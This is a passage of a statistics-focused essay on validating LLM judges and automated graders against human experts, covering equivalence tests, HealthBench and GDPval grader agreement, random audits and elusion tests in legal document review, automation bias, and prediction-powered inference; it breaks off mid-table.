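He, Leng and colleagues (*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, 2025) ask instead whether a model can join a group of annotators without changing how much the group agrees. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. They calculate alpha for the human group, then replace each person in turn with the model and recalculate it. They repeat this on random resamples of the cases to see how much the difference in alpha varies by chance.

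To test for equivalence, He et al. use two one-sided tests, which start by assuming that the difference exceeds a set margin in one direction or the other. The model passes only if the data rule out both possibilities. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because it starts by assuming that there is no difference, so a tester could "show" equivalence by collecting too little data to detect a difference.

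The model passed the equivalence test on MovieLens, a set of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, which concerns the truthfulness of political statements (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result does not prove that the model differs from people, since a larger sample might have shown equivalence.

The equivalence test and the alternative annotator test reward different behaviour. According to a theorem by Calderon and colleagues, the ideal model for the alternative annotator test always gives the majority verdict. Such a model would raise agreement in any group it joined, perhaps by enough to fail the equivalence test. The equivalence test suits a researcher who wants a model to reproduce the range of human opinion. An organisation that wants the panel's consensus on each case would do better with the alternative annotator test, though neither test checks whether the consensus is right.

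### GDPval, HealthBench and their successors

Most published benchmarks report how often the model agrees with experts and how often experts agree with one another, but don't formally test the difference. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks, such as legal memos and sales forecasts, from 44 occupations. Professionals compare two anonymous pieces of work and choose the better one or call a tie. OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate these comparisons. The grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

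That five-point difference is larger than it looks, because the measure gives half credit when only one of two graders calls a tie. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The automated grader scores about 16 points above 50%, and the professionals about 21. The automated grader also agrees less with the professionals on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Because it is based on GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that it may favour its own style. They exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks as unsuitable for automated grading and still recommend human graders.

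HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots on medical conversations. Physicians decide whether an answer meets criteria such as giving suitable advice in an emergency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data contain 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the automated grader, GPT-4.1.

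The grader's overall macro F1 was 0.709. F1 measures how well a grader identifies the cases that deserve a given label, penalizing both missed cases and false alarms. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with them on 77% of decisions but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

*MeditronFO* (2026) reports that another model, Google's open Gemma-4-31B, scored higher than physicians on this measure, with a macro F1 of 0.698 against 0.672 for physicians compared with their colleagues. As with the radiologists who depart from the usual verdict, a higher score does not show that the model judges medical advice better than a physician does.

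Two graders can both match physicians about as well as physicians match each other and still give different scores. *MeditronFO*'s grader, Gemma-4-31B, and OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, both meet this baseline, but Gemma-4-31B scored one chatbot 6.4 points lower on part of HealthBench. A developer who compared scores from the two graders could mistake a stricter grader for a worse chatbot, so *MeditronFO* compares chatbots only under a single grader.

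The physicians' disagreement also comes partly from how OpenAI wrote the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in decisions, so removing unusually harsh or lenient graders would barely reduce the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Most of the variation remained unexplained. If clearer cases made the physicians more consistent, a model that only just reached the old baseline might fall short of the new one.

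Newer medical benchmarks use agreement between experts as a baseline for accepting a grader. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, sets the baseline at the agreement between its two physicians, an F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.51. Each physician agreed more closely with the final adjudicated labels, with F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898, partly because those labels came from their own judgments. A grader with an F1 of 0.76 against the final labels would therefore meet the baseline but match those labels less well than either physician did.

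*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 matched decisions each. In one group, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, who are still in training, while in the other, 39 of the 45 were more senior attending physicians. The disagreement between the groups may therefore reflect differences in experience as well as ordinary differences of opinion.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked three senior physicians to grade 159 answers. It scored each physician against the shared verdict of the other two, with a fourth physician deciding when those two disagreed. The paper accepts the automated grader if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is weak because a smaller sample widens the interval,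 which makes the grader more likely to pass. The equivalence test and the alternative annotator test are instead harder to pass with a smaller sample.

### Agreement and kappa across 21 judges

The largest recent audit of LLM judges, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), gives reason to doubt raw agreement figures. It tested 21 models on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people compared pairs of chatbot answers, the models' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap was between 34 and 41 points for every judge.

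Chance agreement can explain only a small part of the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, since the possible verdicts are "A", "B" and "tie". Correcting 85% for that gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Their measure of raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. Most of the gap is probably due to the judges' poor recognition of ties.

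A kappa near 0.5 is also a better result on MT-Bench than it sounds, because the experts' own kappa was 0.49 in the smaller sample that Calderon and colleagues used. The samples and the versions of kappa differ, but the better judges in the audit seem to agree with people about as well as experts agree with each other.

The more troubling result comes from JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer rather than the one people prefer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.28. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the top two on both. For many of the judges, agreement with human preferences poorly predicted how well they could recognise a correct answer.

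High reliability scores can also mislead. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pair again, but on 19% of MT-Bench pairs it changed its verdict when the two answers switched places. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* gives an example with KR-20, a standard measure of how consistent the results are across a test's items. KR-20 was 0.522 for an LLM judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it reflected the set of cases, not the judge.

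### Cases with more than one acceptable answer

Two raters can disagree about whether a comment is toxic because both answers are reasonable, but every comparison so far treats a disagreement as a mistake by someone. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that the usual way of collecting labels hides when more than one answer is reasonable. Most rating tasks use forced choice, so each rater must pick one answer. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

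Forcing raters to choose one label hides which other labels they would accept. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 40% call it harmless. Each rater might think their own answer is the only reasonable one. Or 20% might insist on "toxic" while the other 80% accept either answer and choose between them at random. Both cases produce the same split, but 40% of raters would reject "toxic" in the first case and none would in the second.

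Forcing raters to choose one label can lead a tester to pick the wrong judge. Suppose 60 of 100 comments have one reasonable label, and the other 40 could reasonably be labeled toxic or harmless. The human raters, forced to choose, call all 40 ambiguous comments toxic. Judge X does the same but mislabels 10 of the 60 clear comments. Judge Y labels all 60 clear comments correctly and calls the ambiguous ones harmless. X agrees with the raters on 90 comments and Y on only 60, so the tester would pick X, even though X made 10 mistakes and all of Y's labels were reasonable.

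Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. In bad cases, validation based on forced choices selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their response-set method selected. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gave a figure of 34%, also for a bad case, but it came from testing five models on one task, rating toxic comments.

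Using response sets does not require relabeling everything in the same way. For a yes-or-no question, raters can record the same information with a "maybe" option if they are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Response sets would not suit every task, however. Two radiologists may both have sensible grounds for conflicting readings of an X-ray, but the patient either has a collapsed lung or does not, so accepting both readings would hide a mistake.

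### Adjudication

A majority vote among experts is a crude way to find the right answer when there is one. It gives careful and careless readers the same weight and ignores any evidence that only the minority noticed. The rule used to compare a model with the experts can also greatly change how much they appear to agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an LLM judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority on only 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert becomes easier as the panel grows.

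In adjudication, experts who disagree discuss the case and settle on a verdict. Krause and colleagues at Google tested the value of adjudication in a 2018 study of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that doctors grade from photographs of the back of the eye. Three retina specialists graded the photographs separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. In the separate grading, the majority had often missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease.

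Agreement with the adjudicated grades, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.82 to 0.91 for the individual retina specialists, 0.80 to 0.84 for general ophthalmologists, and 0.84 for Google's model. The specialists had an advantage because their own grades had contributed to the consensus. The study also showed that a developer does not have to adjudicate every label. The researchers trained the model mostly on ordinary grades and tuned it on a small adjudicated set. Together, this tuning and the use of sharper images improved the model's performance considerably.

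Discussion helps most when one expert notices something the others can confirm once it is pointed out. It helps less when no one can see the relevant sign in the photograph. A confident or senior member may also persuade colleagues to give up a correct judgment, and the final verdict includes no record of this.

### Estimating the truth from several readers

Latent class models offer a way to improve on majority voting without any discussion. They treat the truth as a hidden variable and estimate it together with each reader's error rates. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of patients before surgery. The calculation starts with the majority verdicts and estimates how often each reader errs if those verdicts are right. It then recalculates the probability of each possible truth:

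P(truth = t | labels) ∝ P(truth = t) × P(label 1 | t) × P(label 2 | t) × …

The new probabilities give new error rates, and the calculation repeats until the numbers settle.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose half of all X-rays are abnormal, reader A is right 95% of the time, and readers B and C are each right 60% of the time. If A calls an X-ray abnormal and B and C call it normal, the odds that it is abnormal are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)² = 8.4 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

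Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that even two tests can be enough if the tester applies them to two populations with different rates of the disease. The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of ill people in each population. The four possible combinations of the two results give three independent figures for each population, or six in total. The method assumes that each test's error rates are the same in both populations, so it can fail under the kinds of distribution shift described earlier.

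Both methods also assume that readers err independently among cases with the same true answer. Shared errors can break this assumption without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 X-rays come from patients with a collapsed lung. The collapse is not visible in 500 of these X-rays, so all three readers call them normal. Each reader independently detects 90% of the other 1,000, and for simplicity, no reader raises a false alarm.

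Each reader then flags 900 X-rays, each pair of readers flags 810 in common, and all three flag 729 in common. A latent class model would estimate each reader's sensitivity as 810 / 900 = 90% and the number of ill patients as 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. It would predict that all three readers flag 1,000 × 0.9³ = 729 X-rays, as observed. In fact, 1,500 patients are ill, and each reader's sensitivity is only 60%.

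Something similar would happen with the Melbourne data. Judging by the published rates, the software found about 66 of the 171 cases of pneumothorax and the radiologists found about 56, including about 44 that the software also found. Someone who had only the X-ray readings and treated the software's and radiologists' errors as independent would estimate 66 × 56 / 44 = 84 cases, about half the true number.

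More elaborate latent class models allow for dependence between readers, but they require further assumptions about its form, and the simpler model already fits the example perfectly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer them. Adding a fourth reader of the same X-rays would not reveal the problem either, because that reader would miss the same 500 patients. CT scans could reveal it quickly. All three readers called 9,001 of the X-rays normal, and the latent class model predicts that only about one of those patients is ill. If doctors scanned 200 of these patients at random, they would find about 11 collapsed lungs on average.

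## Having experts check a random sample

A spot-check audit can work like the random CT scans, with an expert's verdict in place of the scan. If the tester picks cases at random, how often the expert and the model disagree on them is an estimate of how often they would disagree across all the cases the model has judged.

This estimate needs no assumption about the model. Suppose a radiologist would disagree with the model on 20,000 of the million unread X-rays. Each randomly drawn X-ray then has a 2% chance of being one of them, whether the model's mistakes are scattered or follow a pattern. Because the randomness comes from the tester's draw, the tester can calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. The number of unread X-rays hardly affects this error, so a random sample of 300 gives about as accurate an estimate for a million X-rays as for 10,000.

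The guarantee holds only if the cases are chosen purely by chance. If experts check only X-rays that a doctor has queried, the results apply only to queried X-rays, and if they skip blurry images, the results don't cover blurry images.

An audit may find no errors at all, which does not mean that there are none. If the model's error rate is r, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The tester looks for the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

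(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 checks without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. That still allows nearly 10,000 errors in a million X-rays. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

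### Weak groups and uneven samples

A model can have a low average error rate and still do badly on one group of cases. Suppose 95% of the X-rays are of adults, on whom the model errs 1% of the time, and 5% are of children, on whom it errs 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten children. If the auditor found three errors among them, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on children would be about 7% to 65%.

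In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the cases into groups and draws a set number from each. With 100 adults and 100 children, the margin of error for the children shrinks to about nine percentage points. But the raw error rate is now misleading, because children make up half the sample and only 5% of the X-rays. The auditor would expect to find one error among the adults and 30 among the children, or 15.5% overall.

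Weights correct this. Each sampled adult represents 9,500 X-rays and each sampled child represents 500, so the estimated number of errors is 9,500 × 1 + 500 × 30 = 24,500, or 2.45% of a million. The general formula is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

error rate = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ / πᵢ

N is the total number of cases, eᵢ is 1 if the auditor finds an error in case i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that case i is sampled. The sum is over the sampled cases. A case with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when it is selected, so every case counts once on average and the estimate is unbiased.

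Testers often don't know in advance which groups the model does poorly on, but they can check more of the cases on which it has low confidence and weight the results in the same way. A model can also be confidently wrong, and an audit limited to low-confidence cases would miss those errors. Checking only a few high-confidence cases makes the estimate unstable. If the tester had used just 10 of the 200 checks on adults, each would represent 95,000 X-rays, and one error among them would add 9.5 percentage points to the estimate.

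For LLM judges that search records of AI behaviour for a particular pattern, Dubois and colleagues recommend stratifying the sample by the judge's verdict, its uncertainty and the outcome of the task. They add that if a judge reports only the cases where it finds the pattern, the auditor should also sample the unreported cases, because any it missed would be among them.

Another approach gives up the guarantee to reduce noise. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of cases and calculates how well the LLM judge agrees with other language models on each. People then label only the subset on which that agreement is closest to its value across all cases. Across 15 datasets, the resulting estimates of the judge's agreement with people were on average 18.7% closer to the true value than estimates from a random subset. The method relies on disagreement between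 models to predict disagreement between models and people, which may fail if the models make the same errors. It is therefore better suited to choosing a judge with few labels than to certifying one. Other methods keep the random sample and use the model's ratings of the remaining cases to reduce the noise.

### The elusion test

Random audits are most developed in American litigation. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, which can mean sorting through millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents, a model trained on those labels sorts the rest, and nobody reads most of the documents it discards. In an elusion test, lawyers check a random sample of the discarded documents for relevant ones.

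Suppose the model discards 500,000 documents, and lawyers find 15 relevant ones in a random sample of 1,500 of them. The elusion rate is 1%, so the model has missed about 5,000 relevant documents. If the review found 45,000, it found 45,000 of the 50,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 90%. Sampling error in the elusion rate alone means recall could plausibly be from about 85% to 94%.

A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. If the same review had found only 2,500 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 1% would mean a recall of 33%. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties in the 2024 case *Tremblay v. OpenAI* disagreed about which of the two measures to use and how precise it had to be. The plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and the defendants proposed 95% with a margin of five. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' proposal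 requires a sample of about 3,400 documents and the defendants' requires about 385.

One of the most detailed protocols comes from an antitrust case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, in which Gilbert (2018) ordered an audit of 3,000 documents for any review that used software to exclude documents. The sample contains 500 documents that the review marked relevant, 500 that a person marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded without anyone reading them. A lawyer who knows the case then judges the relevance of all 3,000 as a single set, without knowing each document's group or earlier label.

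The table shows how the recall calculation works, using invented numbers.

| Group | Documents | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 50,000 | 450 of 500 | 45,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 100,000 | 10 of 500 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by software | 400,000 | 15 of 2,000 | 3,000 |

Estimated recall is again 45,000 / 50,000 = 90%. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the number is not decisive. The parties must also consider what the missed documents contain, since one incriminating email matters more than a thousand duplicate newsletters. The side that did the review must give its opponent a table of the lawyer's verdicts and copies of any relevant documents the audit found, unless they are legally privileged. Reviews done entirely by people get a similar audit, with 2,500 documents from the irrelevant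 pile.

### How reliable the auditors are

Recall calculated this way depends on what the auditor considers relevant, and lawyers often disagree about that. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, re-examined a review of 1.6 million documents that 225 lawyers had done for a US Justice Department investigation. About two years after the review, two teams of experienced reviewers read the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. The teams agreed with the original review on 76% and 72% of documents, and with each other on 70% (kappa 0.24).

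Oot himself, a senior lawyer, then settled the documents on which the two teams disagreed. The final count was 955 relevant documents, of which the original lawyers had marked only 216. By that standard, the original review's recall was 23%, far below the range in the chicken case. But the later reviewers may have had a broader idea of relevance, since the original lawyers had marked only 488 documents in the sample. The same review could therefore pass or fail an audit depending on who audited it.

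Even a single expert is inconsistent. In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman (2017) studied Roger Christman, an archivist who had sorted 401,960 emails from a former Virginia governor's office. (Grossman also served as special master, a court-appointed expert, in the chicken case and signed its protocol.) At least two years later, Christman rejudged a stratified sample of 2,798 of the emails without seeing his earlier verdicts. The researchers used Horvitz–Thompson weights to estimate how his two sets of verdicts compared across the whole collection.

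Of the emails he selected at least once as subject to a legal hold, which forbids their destruction, he selected 81% both times. For two other questions, the figures were 60% and 64%. The published estimates imply that he gave the same answer about the legal hold for about 99% of all the emails, because the vast majority were clearly unrelated to it. He then judged his 901 contradictory verdicts a third time, sometimes siding with his first verdict and sometimes with his second, but leaning towards "no". He called it "a challenging review", which suggests that many of these were hard cases rather than slips.

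Small errors by the auditor can badly distort an elusion test, because the discarded pile is so large. In the example of 500,000 discarded documents, suppose 5,000 are relevant and the auditor recognises all of them, but wrongly marks 1% of the other 495,000 as relevant. The estimated number of missed documents nearly doubles to 9,950, and estimated recall falls from 90% to 82%. If the review had found only 5,000 relevant documents, its estimated recall would fall from 50% to 33%.

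At the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference, research teams competed to find relevant documents. On four topics, the best teams' estimated recall rose from under 20% in the draft results to about 80% in the final ones, after a senior assessor settled disagreements between the teams and the first assessors. Cormack and Grossman argue that ordinary mistakes can explain the change. The audit sample represented more than 700,000 irrelevant documents, so wrongly marking even well under 1% of them as relevant would have added thousands of documents that the teams seemed to have missed.

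Rereading the documents an auditor marked relevant would remove many false alarms but would not catch relevant documents the auditor overlooked. A fairer check would also include some documents the auditor marked irrelevant.

### Document review by language models

Lawyers have recently begun to use large language models for this work. The models follow written instructions instead of learning from labeled documents, so the final audit may be the first time anyone compares their classifications with a lawyer's. The law firm Quinn Emanuel recommends testing and revising the instructions before running the model on the full collection. But if lawyers revise the instructions until the model does well on one sample, they need a fresh sample to measure its accuracy.

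In December 2025, a British tribunal declined either to require or to forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*, and described it as acceptable where it supplements human review under rigorous checks. A California court went further in mid-2026. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, it accepted LinkedIn's plan to have a language model make the final decision on the relevance of 204,444 documents, with people checking samples from each category. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept such use. Peck, a former judge, wrote the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review, in 2012.

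The plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked for the model's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking it, but did not object to the model making these decisions. The judge refused their request because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over. But ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only LinkedIn has the discarded documents. The plaintiffs therefore cannot measure elusion themselves. Even a statistically sound audit may give outsiders no reason for confidence if they never see the results.

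A week later, in *James v. Cerebras*, another judge in the same district approved a very different arrangement that both sides had agreed to. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties must disclose the instructions they give the model and report any change within three business days. They must also sample the documents it excludes, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and they expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant (the elusion rate). If the model excluded 500,000 documents, it could miss 15,000 relevant ones and still meet that limit, and whether this is acceptable depends on how many it found.

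LinkedIn also used 25 search strings to filter the documents before the model saw them. Sampling the model's discards can't show how many relevant documents the search removed. If the search keeps 80% of the relevant documents and the model finds 90% of those, overall recall is 72%. The plaintiffs wanted the model run on every document, but the judge found this disproportionate because two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. The chicken protocol has the same gap, because it assumes the parties have already established that the collection is adequate.

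Checking matters because lawyers can overestimate how many of the relevant documents their searches have found. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, which Roitblat and colleagues describe, lawyers searching 40,000 documents about a train accident thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20%. This was partly because the documents used words the lawyers had not thought of. One side wrote about "the unfortunate incident", while the other wrote "accident" or "disaster".

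Some lawyers object to relying on such statistics at all. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, describes a mock hearing at which the judge accepted a language model's review because of its recall and its precision (the share of the documents it selected that were relevant). Cameron calls this reliance "precisely the problem". Human reviewers' judgments vary, which is a good reason to treat these figures cautiously, but reviews by people are open to the same doubt.

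### Auditors who see the model's answer

An audit is faster if the auditor sees the model's verdict and only has to confirm or correct it. But the auditor may then accept mistakes they would not have made alone. Psychologists call the pull of a first answer "anchoring" and excessive trust in a machine's answer "automation bias".

The effect can be large. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to about 45%. These radiologists were making diagnoses, though, and an auditor whose job is to find mistakes might be more sceptical.

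Suppose a model errs on 3% of cases, and an auditor who sees its answers accepts two thirds of the errors. The measured error rate will be 1%. If this auditor found no errors in 300 cases, the rule of three would show only that the rate of errors the auditor would catch is below 1%, so the true error rate could still be nearly 3%.

Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors see neither the model's output nor the result that the researcher expects, and that researchers who check their own judges shuffle the cases. For the same reason, the chicken protocol hides how each document was labeled, although the auditor may have worked on the original review. Shuffling matters because the mix of cases can affect judgment. Cormack and Grossman cite evidence that people who see a higher proportion of relevant documents become less likely to call a document relevant.

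Blind review also has a drawback, because the model's answer may reflect something that the auditor missed. An auditor can get some of the benefits of both blind and unblinded review by recording a verdict before looking at the model's answer. But if the auditor then reconsiders only the disagreements, measured agreement can only rise, because the auditor never rechecks cases where both made the same mistake. Reporting agreement before and after reconsideration would show how much it changed.

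At the 2008 Text Retrieval Conference, a research competition, teams could appeal an assessor's verdict to a senior expert, who upheld about 80% of 966 appeals, according to Roitblat and colleagues. The assessors may have made many mistakes, or the teams' objections may have influenced the expert. Critics of the following year's results raised the second possibility because the senior expert's review was not blind. Christman's repeat reviews avoid this criticism because he could not see which verdict he was confirming.

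### Rare errors and changing cases

Random audits are a poor way to find very rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that an error affects fewer than one case in 100,000, an auditor would need to check 300,000 cases and find no errors. The conference's 2008 assessors averaged about 21.5 documents an hour, a pace at which this would take almost 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Dubois and colleagues suggest using a broad automated filter to find likely examples of a rare behaviour, which people then review. This can find errors that a random sample would miss, but it cannot establish how common they are unless the auditor also samples the cases the filter did not flag.

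An audit's results also apply only to the model tested and the kinds of cases sampled. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the underlying model changes, because a new one may respond differently to the same instructions. New kinds of cases also require another audit. If a hospital checks 300 random X-rays every month, only a handful may come from a newly installed scanner, so it would do better to sample that scanner's X-rays separately and at a higher rate.

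A larger sample won't make up for an auditor who can't judge the cases. If the Melbourne radiologists had audited the software from the X-rays alone, they would have approved its verdict on the 93 patients whose pneumothorax both they and the software had missed, however many X-rays they checked. On a hard-to-supervise task, a large random audit would precisely measure how often reviewers approve of the work, which may differ from how often the work is correct.

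## Combining a few expert labels with many model ratings

An audit that uses only expert verdicts leaves out the model's ratings of every case the expert did not check. Those ratings may be wrong, but they can show that a random sample is unusual. Suppose the model approves 84% of the cases in the sample but only 80% of all cases. The sample probably has a higher proportion of good cases than the full set, so the expert's approval rate in the sample is probably a little higher than it would be across all cases.

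Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this. The tester averages the model's ratings over the unlabeled cases, then adds the average gap between the expert and the model on the labeled ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − mⱼ)

N is the number of unlabeled cases and n the number of labeled ones, while m and e are the model's and the expert's ratings, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the labeled cases are a random sample, the estimate is right on average even when the model is poor, because the second term removes the model's bias. Its variance is:

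variance = Var(m) / N + Var(e − m) / n

With many unlabeled cases, the first term almost vanishes. The second is small if the expert and the model usually agree.

Suppose the model approves 80% of 10,000 unlabeled cases. An expert checks another 200 from the same pool, changing 10% of them from yes to no and 4% from no to yes. The corrected approval rate is 80% − 10% + 4% = 74%. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the expert's label minus the model's rating, e − m, has a variance of 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136, so the standard error is √(0.16 / 10,000 + 0.136 / 200), or 2.6 percentage points. With the 200 expert labels alone, it would be √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or 3.1 points. Reaching 2.6 points with expert labels alone would take about 1.4 times as many labels.

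A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the model's ratings count:

estimate = expert's average in the sample + λ × (model's average on the unlabeled cases − model's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value is Cov(e, m) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(m)), which is about 0.66 in the example. It lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, the same reduction as having 1.6 times as many labels. The original method can do worse than the labels alone if the model's ratings correlate only weakly with the expert's. The best λ prevents this, although in practice the tester has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

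The 74% is an estimate of how often the expert would say yes, and it does not make any single verdict more reliable. The model and the expert still disagree on about 14% of cases, or 1,400 of the 10,000. A researcher can use the corrected figure to estimate how many X-rays radiologists would call abnormal, but it does not correct the model's misreading of a particular patient's X-ray.

### The twice-the-data limit

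In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many labels such methods can save when an LLM judge evaluates a new AI model. Experts mark a random sample of the new model's answers right or wrong, and the judge marks as many as the tester likes. They proved that, if the tester uses only these yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. Even with unlimited judge scores, this method is at most as precise as using 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. In the example of the 200 labels, ρ² is 0.38 and the ceiling is 1.61, so rating a million more cases would add almost nothing.

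Their main theorem is that if a judge's scores are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates, then ρ² is at most one half. Adding the judge's scores then helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels.

To see why, suppose the new model errs on 10% of questions. A judge that marked every answer right would be correct 90% of the time. If the actual judge does no better than that, it must raise at least one false alarm for every error it catches, so at most half the answers it marks wrong really are wrong. For a judge that does better than chance, algebra shows that ρ² cannot exceed the fraction of answers marked wrong that really are wrong.

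The saving approaches a factor of two only in favourable cases. If the new model gets 2% of questions wrong, and the judge marks 4% of answers as wrong, including all the real errors, the saving is a factor of 1.96. If the model gets 10% wrong, and the judge marks 10% as wrong but is right about only half of those, the saving is a factor of 1.25.

A judge can agree with the experts on most answers and still save no expert labels. If the new model is right 95% of the time, a judge that marks a random 5% of its answers wrong agrees with the experts on about 90% of them, but provides no information about which answers are right. Raw scores from a judge weaker than the models can also rank them backwards. If several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right, they differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. Every correct answer to those questions disagrees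 with the judge, so the best model gets the lowest score. Here, the most a tester can gain by correcting the scores is a factor of 1.125.

Dorner and colleagues usually found modest savings. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench, the best possible factor stayed below two unless the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no scores raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B. They also cite earlier applications of the method, in which the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

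The limit depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model it evaluates. Better judges do not remove it, because a newly released model may be better than any available judge. The limit does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four.

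### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Another approach, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, uses the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

estimate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of cases the model approves, q₁ is how often it approves cases the expert would approve, and q₀ is how often it rejects cases the expert would reject. In the 200-label example, the expert approved 148 cases, of which the model approved 140, so q₁ is 94.6%. The expert rejected 52, of which the model rejected 32, so q₀ is 61.5%. The estimate is (0.80 + 0.615 − 1) / (0.615 + 0.946 − 1), which is again 74%.

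This formula has an advantage under label shift, when only the share of good cases changes. Suppose the expert would approve only 50% of a new batch. The judge would approve 0.5 × 94.6% + 0.5 × 38.5% = 67% of it. The table shows what each method would report if the tester reused the 200 old labels.

| Method | Old cases (true rate 74%), with standard error | New cases (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|
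| Model's ratings alone | 80% ± 0.4 | 67% |
| Expert labels alone | 74% ± 3.1 | 74% |
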